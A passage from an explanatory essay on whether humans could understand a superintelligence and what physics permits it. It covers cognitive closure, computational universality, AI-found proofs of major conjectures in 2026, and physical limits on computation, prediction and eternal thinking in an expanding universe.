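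Sullivan argued that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility". He asked his readers to picture all truths as a square, with human knowledge as a branching tree inside it. A superintelligence might find every branch of our tree obvious from birth, and it would explore new branches faster than we could. But it would still be inside the same square, and a broad-minded person with enough time might follow it. He allowed that some ideas might have more parts than a human memory could hold.

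Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by considering language and abstraction. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it seems incapable of any abstract understanding, not because it is some number of steps below us on a ladder of intelligence. Humans can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, so we should be able to understand much about minds far more capable than ours. Hanson accepted that the best account of such minds might need concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think those concepts could not be explained to us.

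Vinge described the singularity as "an opaque wall across the future". Hanson thought our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this.

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most ambitious of these arguments in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans "universal explainers", meaning we can create any explanation that any being could create. He notes that other systems have become universal through small changes. With an alphabet, people can write any word in a language, including words nobody has invented yet, while picture-signs require a new sign for each new word. He thinks human creativity became universal in a similar way.

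According to Deutsch, another mind could exceed ours only in speed and memory, and we can extend both with computers, as we once extended memory with writing. He thinks that insisting on a further, qualitative limit on human understanding amounts to believing in the supernatural, because it implies that part of the world has no explanation.

McGinn would deny this last step. An explanation can exist even if some minds cannot understand it, as dogs cannot understand the explanation of lightning. Deutsch therefore has to show that we can understand any explanation that some mind can understand. Nagel's imaginary people are a problem for Hanson too, since like us they have language and some capacity for abstraction, yet they cannot understand some theories.

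### What computational universality proves

Sullivan and Deutsch both draw on a mathematical result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. He described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and proved that one such machine can imitate every other. If the tape contains a description of another machine, the universal machine can carry out that machine's steps. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can do the same. This property, called computational universality, means that a person could execute any computation a superhuman mind could.

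Suppose a superhuman mind is a computer program that takes 10¹⁵ steps per second, and you work through it by hand at one step per second without stopping. You would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its thinking. You could perform every step correctly without understanding any of the thoughts. You would then be in the position of Searle in his Chinese room, not understanding the thoughts even if the whole system of person, pencil and paper did.

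Universality is also too easy to achieve to guarantee understanding. In a row of cells, each black or white, a simple rule can set each cell's next colour using only its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Matthew Cook proved that one of them, Rule 110, is universal. A long enough row of cells following it could therefore carry out any computation, but nobody thinks that Rule 110 understands general relativity.

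Sullivan's comparison with computers is therefore correct about which computations we can carry out, but it doesn't settle what we can understand. Deutsch recognizes this difference, so he speaks of explaining rather than computing. But Turing's theorem about universal computation has no counterpart for universal explanation. Deutsch bases his claim on the record of science so far and on his view that any limit would be arbitrary.

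Another result from the 1930s suggests that some truths will be out of reach simply because their proofs are too long. If a computable formula could tell us, from a statement's length, the greatest length its proof could need in a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, we could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no procedure can do this, so no such formula exists, and even the shortest proofs of some one-line theorems would fill a library.

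A being that could take in proofs a thousand times longer than any human can might understand some theorems that we would have to accept on trust. Mathematicians can sometimes shorten a proof by adding new axioms, so the limit is not quite fixed. People might also enlarge their own memories. But if they had to enlarge them a thousandfold, Deutsch's view would hold only for augmented people, and Vinge would be right about humans as they are now.

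### A proof that would take 300,000 years to read

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published a proof of this kind for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which anyone can understand. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The problem is whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

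If you colour 3 and 4 red, 5 has to be blue. But 5 also belongs to the triple 5, 12, 13, so 12 and 13 cannot both be blue. Each choice restricts others, and the restrictions accumulate as the numbers grow. Heule and his colleagues proved that a successful colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways of colouring the numbers up to 7,825 in two colours, a figure with more than two thousand digits. The researchers used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce the search to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer eliminated in two days. The full proof takes up about 200 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹⁴ characters. Reading it at 20 characters a second, without sleeping, would take about 300,000 years.

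No step in this proof requires a concept that humans lack, and a patient child could check any one of them. A city of 300,000 people could divide up the text and finish reading it in a year, but none of them would then understand why colouring first fails at 7,825. There may be no reason beyond the trillion cases, in which case a superintelligence would read the proof faster than we do but would not understand it any better.

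If we test the new mind by imagining it slowed to human pace, it differs from ours in degree. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), however, Scott Aaronson argues that some differences of quantity are so large that we should regard them as differences of quality. He compares reading one 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. A task that is possible "in principle" may need more time or paper than the universe contains.

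Aaronson applies this to understanding. A machine could talk like a person by looking up its answers in a table that lists a sensible reply to every conversation up to a certain length, but the table would be too large to fit in the observable universe. He suggests that part of what we mean by intelligence is the ability to produce good answers without such impossible resources. If so, a mind's efficiency matters, and we cannot dismiss the gap between two minds just because both are universal.

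Reading the 200-terabyte proof non-stop would take about 4,000 lifetimes of 80 years, which is a much smaller gap than the ones Aaronson has in mind. The number of colourings doubles with every extra number, and growth of that sort soon produces problems that need more computation than any computer, or any superhuman mind, could perform. Larger minds could still solve some problems that are too big for humans. The truths they found that way would be closed to us in practice, but because of the amount of computation involved rather than the kind of limit McGinn describes.

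### AI mathematics in 2026

Until recently, mathematicians mostly used computers to search through cases they had set up. In 2026 AI systems began to find proofs of famous conjectures, so it is now possible to ask whether mathematicians understand those proofs.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe moving fluids, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, it can. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) specify that the result concerns the "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

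OpenAI published a 166-page paper together with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians accepted the result as correct, largely because the Lean code passed its checks, but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans" and complained that it does not separate the important parts from the routine ones.

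This looks more like bad writing than cognitive closure. Human mathematicians were already close to a solution, and about 10,000 AI agents had produced OpenAI's solution in 88 hours, under pressure to finish first. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge also found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So readers who struggled through the 166 pages may have been studying a proof that no computer had checked.

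In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts covering 372 families of results. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and many of the proofs came with Lean versions. A computer can check the reasoning in the Lean versions, but people still have to check that the formal statements match the papers' claims. Experts have to check the other proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who would treat any claim that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until outsiders could use the model. The results could be true even if that claim is false.

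Later that month OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof establishes that the theory is mathematically sound, which is the first half of another Clay problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, after spending two weeks on the decision and checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof.

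Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, nevertheless had a good idea of where the proof came from. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, which were very complicated but faced no obvious obstacle. Witten believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the machine did more work of a familiar kind, which would be a change of the first degree.

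### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The most extreme case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary proof.

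The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the Riemann Hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several independently written checkers accepted every step, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. It is hard to see what further test of correctness anyone could run on a proof of this size.

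Nobody understood the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, including its author, Alpöge. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he credited the decisive idea to Claude and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) adds that, by his own account, Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. For a few days, mathematicians could be almost certain that the most famous conjecture in their field was true, but nobody could explain why.

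Volunteers who tried to remove unused code from the proof could cut only about 8% of it. But by 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Most of the original length came from how Claude first found the proof and was not needed to establish the result.

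Human understanding has followed more slowly. The Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, from Root.cz, says that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict. For example, the only whole number from zero to a million that is divisible by 2²⁰ is zero, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The real argument is vastly more complicated, but humans can grasp at least this much, which a goldfish could not.

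There are still large gaps. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein's written account, prepared with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was incomplete. Two other expositions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI did much of the writing and no independent human has reviewed either in full. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* notes that the short version's makers stress that no mathematician has read it through. Mathematicians can therefore check the whole proof, but they can only outline it roughly and explain parts of it.

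So far this is closer to Hanson's fog than to Vinge's wall. The proof was opaque when it appeared, but within ten days experts could describe its main ideas, with AI doing part of the explaining. If more capable minds are willing to simplify their discoveries for us, we may understand far more than we could have worked out alone, just as Twain would have needed a guide to understand 1997. Human mathematicians have long divided understanding among themselves too. About a hundred of them contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof thousands of pages long that hardly anyone has read in full.

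A human may also have proved the Riemann Hypothesis without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote unaided. Mathematicians are still working through it.

But these results are a poor test of cognitive closure, because people chose all the questions. Humans formulated the Riemann Hypothesis and wrote the definitions in Mathlib, and Claude learned mathematics from human writing. A truth that required concepts we cannot form would not have been on anyone's list of open problems. If an AI system stated such a truth in Lean, we might be able to confirm the theorem but not understand what it was about, because its definitions were too long and strange.

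Mathematics is also unusual in letting us check an answer that we do not understand. Nobody has a proof checker for theories of consciousness. If a superintelligence found McGinn's missing connection between the brain and experience and tried to explain it to us, we might be unable to tell the right answer from nonsense.

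## What the known laws of physics leave room for

A superintelligence whose explanations nobody could follow would still be a physical object. It would need energy and give off heat, and its parts could not signal to one another faster than light. At the 1998 symposium, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that we can use facts like these to say reliable things about the far future even if we cannot predict what will happen in it.

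### Ruling futures out

Nielsen answered the claim that nobody can predict anything about a world dominated by superhuman machines by pointing out that predictions don't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. A forecaster only has to judge some futures more likely than others, and can start by ruling out impossible ones.

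His first example was special relativity. If Einstein's theory is right, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Nobody has ever observed such a signal, and physicists have other reasons to think it impossible. We can therefore rule out instant communication between the stars without knowing what technology engineers will have in a thousand years.

Nielsen's second example shows that a limit can go unnoticed for decades in an accepted theory. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts of quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Even if we had the final laws of physics, we would probably still have many of their consequences to discover.

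He was particularly critical of what he called the "Defeatist Hypothesis", the idea that future technology will achieve anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict it. He argued that even if technology will achieve all this, we still have to find out what the laws allow, and we know surprisingly little about that.

This is a good argument, but it depends on physics that may be partly wrong. It also leaves many possibilities open. For example, relativity rules out reaching the nearest star in a week, but not reaching it eventually.

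### What a superintelligence could not do

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. As a rough guide, they imagine it reliably beating tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years. They stress that even this system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. The limits they list concern experiments, observation, the manipulation of matter, computational complexity, logic, and the speed and energy of computation.

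Experiments happen in real time. If a culture of bacteria takes twelve hours to grow, a mind running a million times faster than ours would wait almost 1,400 years of its own time to see the result. It could avoid the wait by simulating the bacteria accurately enough, but organisms, economies and the weather are all hard to simulate precisely. Marcus Hutter, who helped write the report, has suggested that minds living inside a computer might notice only that the physical world outside seemed to slow down as they sped up towards a singularity.

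Moving matter takes energy as well as time. In 1998 Bostrom mentioned, as one of the more radical possibilities, that the Earth could be turned into a giant computer within a few days. Pulling the whole planet apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The sunlight that falls on Earth would take more than 40 million years to supply this much energy, and the Sun's entire output would take about a week. Converting only the surface would take much less energy, but anyone who expects the whole planet to be converted in a few days has to explain where the energy would come from.

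A superintelligence would also need evidence. Hutter devised a mathematical model of an ideal learner, called AIXI, which starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and revises their probabilities as it observes more. No other agent does better on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight, and no computer can run AIXI exactly. Yet even AIXI starts without knowing its surroundings and has to explore them. A superintelligence could learn more from the available evidence by thinking harder, but only up to a point.

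The limits of logic are the strictest, since they would hold under any physics. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The program would run forever if the result was "stops" and stop if the result was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way. A superintelligence couldn't write a perfect checker either, although it could settle many particular cases that we cannot.

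Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits are of little help with the questions people most want answered. We cannot tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1800. Nielsen's method works best on feats that would break a general law, but most of the feats people hope for or fear would not break one.

### How much a kilogram could compute

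The physical limits on computing are easier to calculate. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found the minimum cost of erasing information. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0 when it might have held either 0 or 1. Two possible states have become one. But the basic laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the difference between them must survive somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The smallest possible amount of heat is

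E = k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. At a room temperature of 300 K, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit.

Von Neumann had guessed that every logical step must dissipate this much energy. As the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, that guess was wrong, because a step that can be undone destroys no information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers could perform any calculation using only such steps. In principle, then, a mind could think while dissipating almost no energy, except when it erased information.

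In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's limit is enough power to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erased a hundred bits, the same 20 watts could support 70,000 times as many operations as Carlsmith's first figure. Today's AI chips are much further from the limit. A leading chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations a second on 700 watts, more than two million times the minimum under the same hundred-bit assumption.

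Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on speed. A system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A logical step is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ steps per second. Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer. By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second. Dividing the work among many parts does not raise the total, because each part has less energy and works more slowly.

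To reach the limit, this "ultimate laptop" would have to turn all of its mass into usable energy. Using its full memory at that energy, it would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, and nobody knows how to control matter in such a state. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion steps, removing the errors would mean giving off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun does. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* also argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of about a thousand for a highly parallel computer and about a billion for one that works step by step.

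A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off more than 150 times as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth. It would have to erase almost no bits or run far more slowly. Heat would limit any machine we can realistically imagine long before the quantum speed limit did.

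Memory has a maximum too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold no more than 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, that is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's more detailed estimate for his laptop is much lower, at 2 × 10³¹ bits. Because of this limit, a mind with a fixed size and energy can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states.

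These bounds rule out omnipotence but leave a great deal of room. At Landauer's limit, if each operation erases a hundred bits, the sunlight reaching Earth could support about 6 × 10²⁰ minds running at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or around 75 billion for each person now alive. Because the bounds apply only to operations and bits, they limit how much thinking there could be but don't determine whether any of it would be of a new kind.

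### Problems that outgrow any computer

For some problems, more speed helps little. Suppose a problem involves a series of yes-or-no choices and can only be solved by trying every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. A computer that tried 10¹⁵ combinations a second could try every combination of 74 choices in a year. The ultimate laptop, which is more than 10³⁵ times faster, could handle 193 choices in the same time. A computer of the same kind made from the whole mass of the Sun could handle 327 if it ran for ten billion years.

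Nielsen gave the example of Succinct Circuit Value, a problem that computer scientists have proved neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently. A superintelligence could solve small cases, but even cases of fairly modest size would need more time or memory than it could ever have.

Most practical problems are less hopeless because they have structure that a clever solver can use, as in the colouring problem about Pythagorean triples. Approximate answers are also often good enough. Nobody has proved that the hardest-looking everyday problems, such as finding the best timetable for a large school, require a search of this sort. Nobody knows whether every problem whose answers are easy to check can also be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question. If so, a superintelligence might find a fast method and become far more powerful than most computer scientists think possible.

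### Why a fast mind has to be small

The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. A signal in the brain's fastest fibres can travel from one side to the other in about a millisecond. In a mind that ran a million times faster but kept the same ratio between the speed of its thoughts and the delay between its parts, signals would have to cross in a billionth of a second. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so the mind could be no wider than that. Many of the brain's long fibres are ten or more times slower than the fastest ones. A mind that could tolerate equivalent delays could be a few metres wide, but not the size of a city.

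A larger mind can stay as closely connected as a brain only by thinking more slowly. Light would take about 42 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, so a planet-sized mind with that degree of connection would run at about a fortieth of human speed. Its parts could think faster on their own, but they would then be more like separate people. If two minds running a million times faster than ours were on opposite sides of the Earth, each would wait at least about a day of its own time for the other to answer a question.

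This delay makes a single, very fast mind spread across a planet or galaxy unlikely. If bandwidth and delay help to determine where one self ends and another begins, as Vinge suggested for bandwidth, a civilisation of fast minds would probably contain a great many selves. Kurzweil's universe that "wakes up" could not do so as one quick-thinking individual, because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy alone.

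Engineers could reduce the delay by making the computer smaller, and Lloyd took this idea to its extreme. Light crosses his one-litre laptop in the time a bit takes to flip ten billion times, so most of the computation has to run in parallel. Compressing the same kilogram into a black hole would remove this problem, because a signal could get round the hole in about the time one bit takes to flip. But the hole would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, having performed some 10³² operations. Knowing whether anyone could program it, or read the answer in the radiation it gave off, would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody yet has.

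### Forecasts that run out

Chaos limits prediction even for someone who knows the laws of physics perfectly. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error about the future. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. After twenty days, or ten doublings, an error is about a thousand times larger, so instruments a thousand times more precise would extend useful forecasts by only about twenty days. Extending them by a year would require measurements roughly 10⁵⁵ times more precise, and a faster computer could not make up for the missing precision.

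Even perfect instruments may never extend weather forecasts beyond a few weeks. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last.

But a system can be unpredictable in detail and still be partly predictable or controllable. We know that next July will be warmer than next January in London, although nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular afternoon that far ahead. A cyclist cannot predict every wobble, but can stay upright by constantly correcting. Chaos even makes some forms of control take less effort, because a small push at the right moment can have a large effect. Von Neumann hoped to control the weather in this way. A superintelligence might succeed, provided that it kept measuring and pushing, and planned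 no further ahead than it could forecast.

### Thinking forever in a cooling universe

A mind that cannot have unlimited power might still have unlimited time. The longest-lived stars will burn out in about 10¹⁴ years. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that life could continue forever after that on a fixed store of energy, if the universe kept expanding and cooling.

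He assumed that the laws of physics do not change and that we already know the relevant ones. He had good evidence for the first assumption from Oklo in Gabon, where uranium ore became a natural nuclear reactor about two billion years ago. From the samarium left in the ore, physicists can calculate that nuclear and electrical forces have not changed by more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. The second assumption was less secure because it required that protons never decay, and he conceded serious arguments that they do.

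Dyson also assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on any particular material, as people do when they expect an upload to be conscious. If he was right, minds could move into bodies suited to the cold, perhaps clouds of electrically charged dust. Otherwise, life needs warmth and liquid water and will eventually run out of energy.

In Dyson's scheme, creatures think more slowly so that each thought uses less energy. If a living creature were copied with every energy halved, in surroundings at half the temperature, then according to quantum mechanics everything in the copy should happen at half the speed. Dyson supposed that the copy would feel no different. Each thought would produce the same amount of disorder, but at half the temperature this means half as much heat. Since the copy would also think half as often, it would need only a quarter of the power. A society that kept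 cooling could therefore have infinitely many thoughts while using a finite amount of energy.

The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. When the temperature halves, the creature produces a quarter as much heat, but the most its body can radiate falls to an eighth. Below a certain temperature, the creature would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the society would stop thinking for long periods while its radiators kept working, then wake and think until it had to cool down again.

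In one version of the scheme, the society halves both its temperature and the share of time it spends awake whenever the universe becomes four times as old. It then experiences as much subjective time between the years 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ as between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and the same amount in every later tenfold period. Each period uses only about a third as much energy as the one before, so the infinitely many later periods together use less than half as much energy as the first. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last forever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day.

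### The lowest possible temperature

In 1998 two teams of astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every volume of empty space. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman worked out what this would mean for life and reached bleak conclusions.

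First, distant galaxies would recede beyond a horizon from which no signal can reach us. In a little over two trillion years, everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies would become undetectable. Any civilisation could reach only a finite amount of matter and energy.

Second, and worse for Dyson's scheme, an accelerating universe has a minimum temperature. Its horizon fills space with extremely faint radiation, whose temperature, calculated from Krauss and Starkman's figures, is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A society could go below this only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved. The energy needed for each thought would therefore stop falling, and a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

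That number would be finite, but it could be enormous. By Landauer's formula, erasing a bit at this temperature takes about 10³² times less energy than at room temperature.

Krauss and Starkman also argued that the scheme would fail in any expanding universe, even one without acceleration. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and so has the same waste heat problem as the society itself. Any clock made from a finite number of atoms will also eventually break by chance, with nobody awake to repair it. This is probably their least damaging objection, since a society might keep several clocks or sleep in shifts, but these measures would only postpone the failure.

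They also objected, more generally, that a society with a finite amount of matter has limited memory, so it must erase old thoughts to keep having new ones. Each erasure gives off heat and leaves the system with less energy. They argued that a finite body has only finitely many lower energy states to move into, so it can perform only a finite number of erasures. The society could avoid erasure by shuffling the same data forever. They allowed that this might be "nirvana" but did not think it made sense to call it life.

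According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied to the memory argument that his scheme could still work if life were analog instead of digital. An analog mind would store information in quantities that vary smoothly, such as the distances between grains in a cloud of dust. As the cloud grew, its energy states could get closer and closer together. But the same account adds that the scheme does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

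Much therefore depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes a confusing number of incompatible models of dark energy, and life could not last forever under most of them. In 2025 researchers using the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona reported signs that dark energy may be weakening, though the evidence was not strong enough to count as a discovery. If dark energy faded completely, the minimum temperature would disappear too, but the problems of finite energy, broken clocks and finite memory would remain.

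Krauss and Starkman thought civilisations might last more than 10⁵⁰ years before these limits mattered. They also mentioned that someone might escape them by creating a new universe, but considered this vastly more speculative than the rest of their argument.

### Infinitely many thoughts before the end

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that life's best hope of lasting forever was the opposite kind of universe, one that stops expanding and falls back together in a "big crunch". Dyson had declined to study this case in detail because it gave him a feeling of claustrophobia.

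A collapsing universe could shrink faster in some directions than in others, which would make parts of the sky hotter than the rest. Engines could run on the difference, as a steam engine runs on the difference between a hot boiler and the cooler air around it. As the collapse went on, the available energy would grow without limit, and so would the speed of computation. If each thought took half as long as the one before, infinitely many thoughts would fit into the finite time left, like Ord's generations of machines, and life would be endless for those living it.

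Tipler called the final state the Omega Point. He expected the minds approaching it to have enough computing power to bring back everyone who had ever lived, as simulations. *The Beginning and the End* quotes a summary by David Deutsch, who stresses that such a universe would be finite in space and time but have unlimited memory, energy and computing steps.

The theory had serious problems even before 1998. Prospect's *The science of eternity* explains that radiation in a collapsing universe would eventually make the sky hotter than the insides of the stars and destroy them. Minds would have to survive in something other than atoms. To have infinitely many thoughts, they would also need to think in steps shorter than the Planck time of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Tipler relied on known physics under these conditions, but physicists expect it to fail there, and no established theory describes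 what happens on that scale.

Tipler's theory assumes that the universe will eventually collapse, but astronomers later discovered that its expansion is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, the universe will not collapse. Even if dark energy is weakening, the expansion may slow without ever reversing. Tipler replied that intelligent life would eventually halt the acceleration, but no observation supports this.

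An accelerating universe also adds to Vinge's worry that an immortal mind would have to grow or else repeat itself. Bekenstein's bound implies something similar, though over a vastly longer time than Vinge had in mind. A mind with a fixed size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states, so it must eventually repeat one or stop. Tipler's minds could avoid this because their memory would grow without limit. In an accelerating universe, a mind could grow only until it had used all the matter within its reach.

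## Whether the laws of physics could themselves be changed

If a civilisation could change the laws of physics, its minds would no longer be limited by the speed of light, Landauer's minimum heat or the lowest possible temperature. Changing the laws is the boldest part of Porter's Vastening, and most versions of the idea contain no physics. The two proposals that do are changing empty space into a different state and making a new universe. Physicists developed both mainly in the 1980s, for reasons unrelated to the singularity.

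### Fundamental and effective laws

At room temperature, a magnet's field passes through lead. Below about 7 K, lead becomes a superconductor, and currents near its surface make the field fade to almost nothing within a thousandth of a millimetre. Physicists can describe photons, the particles that carry electromagnetic forces, as having mass inside the superconductor, although they have none in empty space.

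A creature that had evolved inside cold lead would conclude that magnetism has a very short range, and would probably call this a law of nature. But electrons and electromagnetism are the same inside the lead as outside it. If someone warmed the lead, the creature's law would stop holding even though no deeper law had changed.

*Laws of Physics* (2023) defines the fundamental laws of a world as the basic postulates of its complete physical theory, from which all the world's other important regularities follow. In our world, classical mechanics is an effective law rather than a fundamental one, because physicists can derive it from quantum mechanics as an approximation. The creature's law of magnetism is also an effective law.

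This definition makes it impossible for anyone to change a fundamental law. If an engineer found a switch that made gravity repel, the true law would always have been something like "masses attract while the switch is off", and the complete theory would have to include the switch. This settles very little, because the switch would have the same effects whichever law was called fundamental. A more useful question is how many of the things that physicists treat as basic, such as the mass of the electron, depend on conditions that someone could alter.

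The electron's mass depends on the value of the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives electrons and quarks their masses much as a superconductor gives mass to photons. Physicists think that in the first instants after the Big Bang, the universe was so hot that the field's average value was zero and these particles had no mass. As the universe cooled, the field settled at its present value, and chemistry eventually became possible. So some effective laws have probably already changed everywhere at once.

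### Tipping the vacuum into another state

Physicists call the lowest-energy state of space the vacuum. On a graph of the energy per cubic metre of space against the value of a field, our vacuum lies at the bottom of a dip. If the curve has a deeper dip somewhere else, ours is a "false vacuum", or metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. In classical physics, the ball would stay there until something pushed it over the rim. Quantum physics also allows it to tunnel through the rim, though this may take an extremely long time.

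Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, compare the process to a phase transition such as boiling. In overheated water, a bubble of steam forms somewhere and grows. In a false vacuum, a bubble of true vacuum appears. Its wall costs energy and its interior releases energy, so a bubble of radius R has a total energy, ignoring gravity, of

E = 4πR²S − (4/3)πR³ε

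where S is the energy of each unit of wall and ε is the difference in energy density between the two vacuums. Since tunnelling can't create energy, the bubble has to appear at the radius where the two terms cancel, which is 3S/ε. From then on, growth releases more energy than the wall costs. Doubling the radius multiplies the area by four but the volume by eight.

The chance that a bubble appears depends exponentially on S and ε. In the simplest case, doubling S multiplies the exponent by sixteen, so a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would fall to about 10⁻⁶⁴⁰. Physicists can therefore know the properties of particles quite precisely and still be very unsure how long a false vacuum will last.

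The bubble starts out smaller than an atomic nucleus and almost immediately expands at nearly the speed of light. Light from the bubble would reach an observer ahead of its wall by less time than light takes to cross a nucleus, so nobody could see it coming. Inside the bubble, Coleman and De Luccia write, "there are new constants of nature", and neither life nor chemistry as we know them could exist.

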